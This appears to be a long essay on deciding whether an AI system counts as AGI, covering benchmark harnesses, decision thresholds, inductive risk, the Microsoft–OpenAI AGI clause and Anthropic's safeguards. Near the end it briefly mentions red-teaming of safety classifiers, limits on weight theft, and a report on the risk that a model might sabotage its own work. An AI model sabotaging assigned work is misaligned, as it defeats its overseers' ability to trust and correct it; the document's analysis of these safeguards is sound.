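Astra scored close to full marks on ARC-AGI-3 only with the adapter that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra didn't. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers things in its trained parameters or on a scratchpad. He cares about whether it can learn and adapt to what people need. His view is the better one for judging the range of work a system can do.

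The amount of reasoning also affects the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting but 17.5% at the low one. With the adapter, it stayed above 96% at every setting. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings, maximum and high respectively. A company that chose the best setting for each test could make a system look broader than any version a customer can run. A fair test would fix one configuration in advance and use it for every test.

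ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built small software libraries for individual games, such as one for navigating a maze and another for predicting where guards would move. Forrester's verdict on tool-building relies on this behaviour. The human testers couldn't run code, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together and doesn't compare them with the human baseline.

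Adding to a model's harness, the software and instructions around it, doesn't always improve its results. Brockman says that some of the instructions OpenAI wrote for its earlier models now make Astra's work worse, because Astra finds better methods on its own. A poor result may therefore be due to an outdated harness.

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then formalised it, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. AGI Society accepts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing but warns against crediting Astra with abilities that another system demonstrated. Astra earned credit only for the formalisation, which is difficult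 work.

Adding up everything a company's systems can do would make AGI too easy to claim. A firm that owned a chess program, a translation program and a tax program would cover more tasks with each program it bought, though each program would stay narrow. The bet's ban on ten separate systems rules this out. A company could, however, connect several models with software that passes each job to the right one. Testers could reasonably judge that combination as a single system. Astra's users couldn't reach the stronger model this way. They couldn't even use everything Astra could do, since the released versions blocked its most advanced cyber capabilities.

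### Astra's result on each criterion

The verdicts below are for Astra with OpenAI's own harness and are based on public evidence. "Untested" means nobody has published a result that would settle the question. For paid work, the nearest evidence is the Remote Labor Index. According to Anthropic's figures from November, Astra matched professionals on about 21% of the index's freelance projects.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
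|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | They thought the models of 2023 already did |
| Conversation and expert-level problem solving (Chen and colleagues) | Met | They considered earlier models sufficient, and Astra is stronger |
| Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks (DeepMind's Competent AGI) | Untested | No agreed list of tasks |
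| No gap found after months of searching (Legg's minimal AGI) | Untested | No published search of this kind |
| Full marks in ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | Published scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Profile of ten faculties compared with adults (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | No full set of tests with human results |
| Learns unfamiliar tasks | Met in small games | Used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
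| Keeps improving at a job for months | Untested | The games last minutes |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met | Fell short of professionals on about four in five freelance projects |
| Completes long, messy work without direction | Untested | Evidence covers mainly well-specified tasks |
| Improves itself without people | Untested | Other models helped to supervise Astra's training, but people ran it |
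| Knows when to decline or ask for help | Untested | No comparison with ordinary adults |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Untested | No panel has judged it |

Astra's one clear failure was in a comparison with professionals, so it does not rule out human-level ability. The untested criteria matter more, especially whether Astra can improve at a job over months and finish messy work without direction, as almost any adult can.

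Later models changed the scores more than the verdicts. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had narrowed the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and roughly doubled Astra's share of freelance projects, though the share was still less than half. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high guessing rate, but there is no human figure to compare it with. Most of the untested rows also need human comparison groups or trials lasting months, so a stronger model alone would not settle them.

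## How sure must one be before treating a system as an AGI?

Nobody has run most of the tests that would show whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. A company or government may still have to decide how to treat such a system. It can compare the probability that the system is an AGI with a decision threshold, the probability above which it is better to act as if the system is one. The threshold depends on how bad it would be to treat a system as an AGI when it isn't one, and how bad it would be to fail to treat it as an AGI when it is.

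### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is an AGI, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Suppose, to begin with, that correct verdicts cost nothing. Saying yes is a mistake only if the system isn't an AGI, so the expected cost of a yes, meaning the average over many such decisions, is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of a no is p × C_FN. A yes is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

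p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for treating a system as an AGI is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and if a false positive is nine times as bad, it is 90%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put a sum of money on either mistake.

If the threshold is 10%, a company should treat a system as an AGI even when it probably isn't one. Homeowners reason the same way when they insure against fires that will probably never happen.

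The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the values that a threshold implies. Someone who won't treat a system as an AGI until they are 95% sure is acting as if a false positive were 19 times as bad as a false negative. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use similar reasoning to work out what values would justify the standards of evidence scientists use. They caution that these values need not be anyone's actual motives. A person may demand 95% out of habit, for example.

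Correct verdicts usually cost something too. Sprinklers limit the damage from a fire but still soak the furniture. C_FP and C_FN should therefore measure only the extra cost of being wrong. C_FP becomes the cost of a false positive minus the cost of a correct no, and C_FN becomes the cost of a false negative minus the cost of a correct yes. Suppose the water does $10,000 of damage with or without a fire, and a fire without sprinklers does $1 million. The extra cost is then $10,000 for a false positive and $990,000 for a false negative, so the sprinklers should come on when the chance of a fire is above 1%.

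Kaivanto and Steel give figures from a 1991 study of tests for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, a correctly diagnosed one $4,361, a false alarm $168 and a correct all-clear $63. A missed case therefore cost $1,798 more than a diagnosed one, and a false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, which gives a threshold of about 5.5%. Ignoring the costs of correct verdicts would lower the threshold to 2.7%, because it would assume that diagnosis prevented all the harm, when it prevented less than a third. Similarly, if the safeguards that follow from classifying a system as an AGI would do little good, missing an AGI does little extra harm, and the threshold should be higher.

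### What an imperfect test adds

Signal detection theory is a method for choosing the pass mark of an imperfect test. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies it to the regulation of AI. Suppose that a test gives every system a score, and that the scores of AGIs and of other systems form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The discriminability of the test, d', is the distance between the two curves:

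d' = (average score of AGIs − average score of other systems) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within each group. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the test can't distinguish the two groups. A randomly chosen AGI outscores a randomly chosen other system 76% of the time when d' is 1, and 98% of the time when d' is 3.

Wherever the testers put the pass mark, some AGIs will score below it and some other systems above it. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times as probable that score is for an AGI as for another system. The cheapest pass mark is the score whose likelihood ratio equals this critical value:

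critical likelihood ratio = (P(not an AGI) ÷ P(AGI)) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

The first fraction is the prior odds against the system being an AGI, meaning the odds before the test. The evidence has to be stronger when AGIs are rarer or false positives are more costly. If we measure scores in standard deviations above the average for other systems, then:

pass mark = d' ÷ 2 + ln(critical likelihood ratio) ÷ d'

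If a system has a 20% prior probability of being an AGI, and a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the critical likelihood ratio is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 4) = 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. The table shows the error rates for this case and for the case where a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative.

| | d' | Critical likelihood ratio | Other systems that pass | AGIs that fail |
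|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative costs four times as much | 1 | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| | 3 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| False positive costs four times as much | 1 | 16 | 0.05% | 99% |
| | 3 | 16 | 0.8% | 28% |

In the first row, 20 out of 100 such systems would be AGIs, and about 14 of those would pass. About 25 of the other 80 would pass too, so most of the yes verdicts would be wrong. This pass mark still gives the lowest weighted total of errors for that test, because a higher one would miss more AGIs, and each miss counts four times as much as a wrong yes.

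If a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, rather than the reverse, the decision threshold rises from 20% to 80%. The evidence must now turn odds of one to four into odds of four to one, which takes a likelihood ratio of 16. The weaker test hardly ever provides evidence that strong, so it misses almost every AGI. Someone mainly worried about false positives therefore needs a good test much more than a high pass mark on a poor one.

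How likely a system was to be an AGI before it was tested matters as much as the harm a wrong verdict would do. Kaivanto and Steel consider a tuberculosis test with a d' of 1, treating a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the best cutoff for each place, the test would wrongly flag about 2% of healthy people in the United States, 10% in Romania and 78% in a province of Zambia. The figures differ only because the disease is more common in Romania than in the United States, and more common still in the Zambian province. Similarly, a high score from a small model with a narrow record should count as weaker evidence of AGI than the same score from the successor to a borderline system.

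It is hard to estimate d' for an AGI test because nobody has a collection of confirmed AGIs on which to calibrate it. Medical researchers can estimate d' because they can find out who really had the disease, sometimes by dissection after death. AGI testers could instead check whether a high score predicts something they can observe, such as whether a system can do an unfamiliar job for three months as well as an ordinary adult. That would give a d' for one ability, but they would still have to argue that the ability is a good criterion for AGI.

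### When to wait for more evidence

A company can also postpone the decision and test more. Suppose that waiting costs w, whatever the system turns out to be, and always leads to the right verdict. If C_FN is 9, C_FP is 1 and w is 0.3, the expected costs are:

| Probability of AGI | Say yes | Say no | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Say no |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Wait |
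| 40% | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Wait |
| 80% | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.30 | Say yes |

Waiting has a lower expected loss than saying no when 9p is more than 0.3, and a lower expected loss than saying yes when 1 − p is more than 0.3. Waiting is therefore best when p is between about 3% and 70%. When p is 10%, saying yes and saying no both have an expected loss of 0.9. At any other value of p, one of them has a lower expected loss than that, so waiting would never be best if its loss were more than 0.9.

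Waiting can be a mistake even inside this range, because more testing may not produce an answer. Suppose each round of tests adds a loss of 0.3 and has a one-in-four chance of settling the question. Getting an answer takes four rounds on average, for an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than the expected loss from deciding immediately, however probable it is that the system is an AGI. Doubts about the definition are the extreme case, since no amount of testing will remove them.

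Delay can also do harm. Suppose the tests cause a loss of only 0.1, but leaving an AGI without safeguards during them adds a loss of 2. The expected loss from waiting is now 0.1 + 2p, and waiting is best only when the probability that the system is an AGI is between about 1.4% and 30%. At 40%, where waiting was best before, the company should now treat the system as an AGI. It might avoid the harm from delay by putting the safeguards in place during the tests, but then the expected loss from waiting would include the loss from unnecessary safeguards.

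Some tests are also too weak to be worth their price. Suppose the prior is 20%, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 4. A test with a d' of 1 then lowers the expected cost of the decision from 0.8 to about 0.49, so it is worth up to 0.31. If a false positive costs 4 and a false negative costs 1, the company would decide without a test that the system is not an AGI, at an expected cost of 0.2. The same test would lower that cost by less than 0.001.

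Kaivanto's model also has a middle range, called "wait-and-monitor", but this one contains the cases in which a test result could realistically change the verdict. Outside it, one mistake is so much worse than the other that a regulator can act without seeing the result. In one illustration, Kaivanto sets the cutoff for this range at the point where only about four results in 1,000 could change the verdict. With that cutoff and a 20% prior, a regulator with a d' of 1 could skip the test and say yes if a false negative were more than about 94 times as bad as a false positive. With a d' of 3, it would have to be about a million times as bad, because a good test can overturn even a strong presumption.

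This range doesn't account for the harm that waiting could do, so being inside it is not enough reason to wait. Even the nearly uninformative test in the last example falls inside it. At the other extreme, a fire alarm can only sound or stay silent, and its designer chooses how much smoke sets it off. This makes sense because fires spread within minutes, so waiting for more evidence would be too dangerous. For AI systems, the harm from waiting depends on what the system is doing in the meantime. Testing a model inside a laboratory for another month is much less risky than doing so after millions of people have begun to use it.

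### Precaution and innovation

Kaivanto uses the model to compare two principles that lobbyists and regulators often treat as opposites. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, which industry groups in the European Union have promoted since 2013, regulators should assess how their rules would affect innovation.

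Kaivanto argues that the two principles are compatible in these weak forms because applying both means considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. The threshold should be low if false negatives are much worse, and high if false positives are. This is right, but it leaves open how bad each mistake would be, which Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will dispute.

Stronger versions of the precautionary and innovation principles conflict. One version of the precautionary principle would forbid an activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause damage. Applied to AGI, this would set the threshold at zero, since no evidence could completely rule out that a capable system is an AGI. A strong innovation principle, which permits everything until someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, sets a very high threshold regardless of how much harm a false negative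 would do.

Precaution is easier to justify when a step can't be reversed. Economists have long argued that a society unsure of the value of a wilderness should hesitate to build on it, because it can build later but can't restore the wilderness. Similarly, a company can't recall a model's parameters once it has published them for anyone to download. If it wrongly decides that the model isn't an AGI, it also loses the chance to act on better evidence later. Kaivanto would count this loss as part of the harm of a false negative.

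Under this model, distrust of tests could also divide people. If someone thinks benchmarks reveal nothing, d' is zero, and their verdict depends only on their prior and on how harmful they think each kind of error would be. They will always say yes if the expected harm of a false negative is even slightly greater than that of a false positive, and always say no if it is slightly smaller. Two people who both dismiss the benchmarks can therefore reach opposite verdicts, with no evidence that could bring them to agree.

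### Should the people who test a system set the standard?

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. They have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should themselves weigh the consequences of such errors.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. They accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, and since no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If Rudner is right, a laboratory that declares "this system is not an AGI" has judged, perhaps unknowingly, how harmful a mistake would be.

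Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them. One hypothesis can bear on many actions, and a mistake can do more harm in some than in others. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe would give either the doctor or the vet the wrong advice.

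This argument works well for AGI. Suppose testers put the probability that a system is AGI at 30%. A regulator with a 10% threshold for extra monitoring should begin that monitoring, while a newspaper that wants to be 90% sure before announcing the arrival of AGI should hold the story. Both would be acting correctly on the same evidence, and a single official verdict would mislead one of them. Kaivanto reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the consequences of a mistake. These depend on the action taken, so nobody can say whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution.

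Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 30%, he said, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, so the scientist must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that his view lacked a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities. For a decision about AGI, the problem is often manageable. Testers can report a range, and a regulator whose threshold is 10% will make the same decision whether the probability is 25% or 35%. If the range is 5% to 40%, the threshold falls inside it, and the regulator will have to ask what the testers disagree about.

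*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a harder problem for Jeffrey by arguing that judgements about the consequences of error can influence the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times over twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and settled it by majority vote. The state of Maine then relaxed its rules on dioxin. Dioxin looks safer if a pathologist classes every borderline slide as healthy rather than cancerous.

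People who grade AI systems face the same choices, such as whether a nearly finished office move counts as a success, or whether an odd solution to a programming task was clever or was cheating. If they are generous every time, the reported probability of AGI goes up, and someone who sees only the final figure can't tell why. Hiding a system's identity from the graders helps against favouritism, but it may not work completely. It couldn't have in the rat study, where pathologists could recognise the animals given higher doses by their visible damage. A more reliable remedy is to publish two totals, one counting every borderline result as a pass and the other counting them all as failures. Readers can then see whether the doubtful cases affect their decision.

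Levi, another philosopher, argued that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy of Science on the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains that for Levi a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, so the harm of acting on it need not affect the standard for believing it. Audi adds that a scientist may believe Rudner's drug isn't toxic, yet intend to test it further and oppose giving it to the public in the meantime. A researcher could likewise believe that a system is not an AGI and still support safeguards, because a 15% chance of being wrong is too high to go without them.

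Levi's distinction applies better to private beliefs than to public statements. When the president of OpenAI says "I think we're there", he is reporting a belief, but investors and governments may act on it. Douglas makes the same point about scientists, whose public claims have effects because of their authority, even when they don't recommend anything. People with such authority can avoid part of the problem by also stating how probable they think it is that a system is an AGI and which definition they are using.

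Accepting hypotheses one at a time also leads to the lottery paradox. In Audi's version, a person who accepts anything with a probability of at least 99.9% will believe of each ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Suppose a government examines 20 systems and finds that each has a 5% chance of being an AGI, independently of the others. It may reasonably conclude of each system that it isn't an AGI, but it shouldn't plan as if none of them were, because the chance that at least one is an AGI is 64%.

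Later work on inductive risk is divided. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that an ideal scientist isn't forced to use ethical or social values in this way, but sometimes should. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* objects that individual scientists would have to frame social decisions and assess their full consequences, which shouldn't be their task. This objection is persuasive for AGI because the people who test a model may know little about the contracts or military plans that depend on the result, and if they work for its developer, their employer has an interest in the answer. They should report their borderline judgements and let whoever is accountable for the action set the threshold.

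### When the definition is also in doubt

So far p has been the probability that a system meets a definition that everyone accepts. People who are also unsure which definition to use could average the probabilities that the system meets each one, weighted by their credence in that definition, as in this invented example.

| Definition | Weight | Chance that the system meets it | Weight × chance |
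|---|---|---|---|
| Can do most mental work that ordinary adults can do | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Outperforms professionals at most paid work | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Has no gap that testers can find in months of searching | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| **Total** | | | **32.5%** |

With a threshold of 10%, the answer is yes. Someone else might agree about everything the system can do but use weights of 5%, 55% and 40%. The total is then about 8%, and the answer is no.

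The weights on definitions are hard to interpret. A 60% chance that the system can do ordinary mental work is a prediction that tests could confirm or refute, but a 50% weight on a definition doesn't predict anything unless there is some fact about what "AGI" really means.

A bigger problem is that averaging assumes each mistake does the same harm under every definition. Suppose a safeguard is needed only if the system outperforms professionals at most paid work. Installing it unnecessarily causes a loss of 1, and leaving it out when it is needed causes a loss of 9. The probability that it is needed is 5%, so the expected loss is 0.95 with the safeguard and 0.45 without it. The company shouldn't install it, even though the weighted average of 32.5% was well above the 10% threshold. If ordinary adult ability were enough to make the safeguard necessary, the probability would be 60%, and the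 company clearly should install it.

The danger a system poses depends on what it can do. A system that can run a fraud for weeks without help is equally dangerous whether or not people call it an AGI. Anyone choosing a precaution should therefore identify the ability that makes it necessary, estimate the probability that the system has that ability, and compare that probability with the threshold for the precaution.

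An exception arises when a payment or legal right depends on the word "AGI" itself. A company whose contract mentions AGI without defining it may have to guess how a court or panel would read the term. It then makes sense to assign weights to the possible readings, because the weights are predictions about what the judges will decide.

### Unknown priors, incomparable costs and tiny probabilities

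The rule needs a prior probability, and for a new kind of system there may be no good basis for one. An error in the prior does more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose the true prior is 20%, the test has a d' of 1, and a false positive counts as a loss of 1 and a false negative as a loss of 9. The best pass mark gives an expected loss of 0.67. Underestimating the odds of AGI tenfold (a prior of 2.4%) leads to a pass mark with an expected loss of 1.53, while overestimating them tenfold (a prior of 71%) raises the loss only to 0.80. It is therefore safer to guess too high when false negatives are the worse mistake, and too low when false positives are much worse.

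The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which needs no prior and chooses the option whose worst expected loss is lowest. With a d' of 1 and false negatives four times as bad as false positives, its pass mark would let through 54% of systems that aren't AGIs and fail 14% of AGIs. Someone with a prior of 31% would choose the same pass mark, and 31% is the prior at which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest. Jeffrey objects that the rule treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear and arranges the world accordingly. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but points out that we lack an account of when. With AGI, a better approach is to try several plausible priors and see whether the decision changes.

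Some people refuse to weigh one error against the other. Kaivanto describes *protected values*, which people won't trade for any amount of something else. A person who holds that no benefit could justify any risk to human control over AI is in effect treating a false negative as infinitely bad. The threshold is then zero, so every system with any chance of being an AGI counts as one. If that person's opponent treats the freedom to innovate in the same way, they can't agree on a threshold by discussing how much worse one error is than the other.

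People with less absolute views may need to agree on very little to reach the same decision. If there is a 30% probability that a system is an AGI, treating it as one does less expected harm when a false negative is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a false positive (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Someone who thinks the ratio is five and someone who thinks it is 50 can therefore both support treating the system as an AGI.

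Even people willing to estimate the consequences of error may be unable to identify them. Regulators sometimes learn about a new product in a "sandbox", a restricted, supervised trial that also keeps the damage from mistakes small. Kaivanto thinks this suits specific applications of AI but not general-purpose models, because their possible uses and misuses are too open-ended for anyone to identify the consequences of error. An AGI would be especially hard to assess because it is general by definition. Estimates will be more reliable when they cover one use at a time, such as letting a system manage a hospital's purchasing.

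A different problem arises when missing an AGI would be far worse than a false alarm. If it would be a million times as bad, the threshold is a probability of about one in a million. No test could show that a capable language model falls below that threshold, because the testers are much more likely than that to have made a mistake. We would therefore have to treat every such model as an AGI, whatever the evidence. Jeffrey notes that arguments of this form are old. He reads Socrates as arguing that knowledge is so valuable that seeking it is worthwhile even if success is very unlikely.

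One response is to ignore risks below some fixed probability. Douglas, for example, says that the chance of being hit by a meteorite is too small to be worth considering. Kaivanto objects to using probability alone, because a risk's importance also depends on how much harm it would do. Kaivanto is right in principle, but the objection depends on telling one in a million from one in a billion, which nobody can do for AGI. The benefits that a false positive might delay, such as cures for common diseases, could also be vast, so high stakes aren't automatically a reason for precaution.

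It helps to consider the cheapest effective precautions first. If monitoring a system costs little and would prevent 90% of the harm from a false negative, it is worth doing even if the system is very unlikely to be an AGI. With monitoring in place, a false negative would do only a tenth as much harm, so the threshold for a more expensive precaution, such as withdrawing the system, rises about tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000. A few more such precautions could raise the threshold for the most expensive one enough that evidence can affect the decision.

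## What does each mistake cost, and how do existing rules allow for it?

The harm from wrongly deciding whether a system is AGI depends on what the decision leads people to do. If the system is declared AGI, a developer might lock down its model, a company might stop paying its partner, or a student might give up on a career.

| What the verdict triggers | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
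|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a model | Users lose access or get refusals to harmless requests, and the developer pays for protections it didn't need | The public suffers misuse or accidents that safeguards would have prevented |
| Public claims | Investors overpay, employers dismiss staff the system can't replace, and people trust the next announcement less | Governments and employers prepare too late |
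| Payments or rights under a contract | One party loses money or rights to the other | The other party loses them instead |
| Plans for work and education | Students avoid careers that would have lasted, and taxpayers fund needless retraining | Students train for work that is disappearing, and displaced workers get help late |

A developer deciding whether to install a safeguard may bear only a small part of the harm from a false negative. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard costs the developer 10, in invented units, and leaving out a necessary one does 1,000 of harm. If the developer bore all the harm, it should install the safeguard whenever the chance of needing it was above about 1% (10 ÷ 1,010). If the public bears 990 and the developer only 10, the developer's own threshold rises to 50% (10 ÷ 20). A developer that follows its own interests will then leave out safeguards the public would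 want. Liability laws and fear of scandal shift some of the harm back to the developer, but no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

Experts share this worry. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. Participants also thought that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). The survey did not cover whether to have thresholds at all, so it is better evidence about how to design them.

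Plans for work and education are easier to hedge. A university can add courses on working with AI without closing its translation department, and a government can set up wage insurance that pays out only if jobs disappear. A false positive does little harm in either case. Closing the department is riskier because rebuilding it would take years.

### The harm that false positives do

People who worry about catastrophe often treat a false positive as cheap, but some false positives do serious harm.

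Regulators have limited staff, so if they class a fluent but unreliable model as an AGI, they may concentrate on it and neglect a narrower system that does more damage, such as a program that wrongly stops people's benefits. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran, one participant warned that a threshold set too low would bring too many models under extra scrutiny every year, and that one set too high would become "a decorative measure".

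Delay can lead to deaths. If a diagnostic system would save 200 people a month, three months of unnecessary restrictions would lead to 600 deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients the system would have saved.

A premature public claim that AGI has arrived rarely harms the people who make it. An employer who believes the claim may dismiss its translators, then find that the system can't deal with difficult clients. The employer can hire again, but the translators have lost months of pay and some will have left the profession.

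A false alarm also makes later warnings less useful. Suppose people believe that an official body would classify 90% of AGIs and 5% of other systems as AGI. A yes from that body multiplies the odds that a system is AGI by 18, which raises a 20% probability to 82%. After some false alarms, people raise their estimate for other systems from 5% to 30%. A yes now multiplies the odds by only three, which raises 20% to 43%. A government that acts only above 50% would have acted on a yes before the false alarms but will now ignore one, even if it is correct. An estimate of the harm from a false positive should therefore include the later false negatives it may cause.

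### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a verdict on AGI could have moved a great deal of money between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through public statements and press reports. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

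OpenAI's Charter defined AGI too loosely to settle a dispute. Until October 2025, according to PPC Land, OpenAI alone had the authority to declare that it had reached AGI, even though it would gain from doing so.

A test based on profit would have limited this power. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is a poor definition of AGI, since a very successful narrow product might meet it. It made more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft, one of those investors, would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn investors everything they were due. But the test concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast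 them.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's financial interests gave them no common threshold for deciding whether a system was AGI. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion a year (an invented figure) until a system is declared AGI. Declaring it a year too early would cost Microsoft $10 billion, and declaring it a year too late would cost OpenAI the same amount. Because the payments depend only on the declaration, Microsoft gains $10 billion from each year of delay, even if the system is already AGI.

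The threshold formula counts only the extra cost of being wrong. For Microsoft, C_FP is therefore $10 billion and C_FN is −$10 billion, so a yes is never cheaper, however strong the evidence. For OpenAI the signs are reversed, and a yes is always cheaper. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% after October 2025, reduced the conflict slightly. If OpenAI kept an extra $10 billion, that stake might gain about $2.7 billion, but Microsoft would still be more than $7 billion worse off.

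OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, including the exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
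- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models made after AGI.

The panel took the final decision away from a company with a stake in it. It also put the burden of proof on OpenAI, because the payments would continue unless the panel was convinced. The fixed dates limited the damage from a mistake in either direction. Microsoft would no longer lose its access to the models if the panel wrongly decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. If the panel wrongly decided that it hadn't, Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's research methods only until 2030. But the announcement didn't give a definition for the panel to use, and with a vague one the experts could have split in the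 same way as the wider debate.

Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead, which is the natural reading because none of the announced terms depends on AGI any longer. Greg Brockman said four months later that AGI had arrived, but this had no effect on the payments.

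Fixed dates suit this dispute because the companies could negotiate directly over money instead of arguing about what counts as intelligence. But they also removed the restriction in the 2019 terms that kept an AGI out of Microsoft's licence. The new licence covers OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. Other people may have valued the restriction for reasons of safety or competition, but they had no part in the negotiation.

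### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it did not know whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

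The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not general intelligence. Anthropic explains that it had to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It had ruled out the need for the higher standard for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not yet for Opus 4, so it applied the standard to Opus 4 and continued testing.

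Some of the new protections were meant to stop people from using the model to make weapons. Separate programs, called classifiers, checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. Other protections were meant to prevent theft. A model's parameters fill a very large file, so Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. At 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a thief would need 100 days to copy a one-terabyte file, which would give Anthropic time to notice.

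If the safeguards were unnecessary, Anthropic would have wasted some computing power and engineering time and blocked some legitimate questions from users. It could loosen the protections later if it found that the model was below the capability threshold. Leaving out necessary safeguards could have contributed to an attack that killed many people. If that mistake would be even 1,000 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, adding them is right when the probability that they are needed is above about 0.1%. The decision was therefore right even if Opus 4 probably didn't need the protections.

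Anthropic said it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, so a later finding that it hadn't would not have proved the company wrong. A developer that admits uncertainty in this way can take a precaution without damaging the credibility of its next warning.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

The same approach became harder to apply to other risks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, without waiting for a clear verdict. This precaution took little effort, so a fairly small chance that the model had crossed the threshold was enough to justify it.

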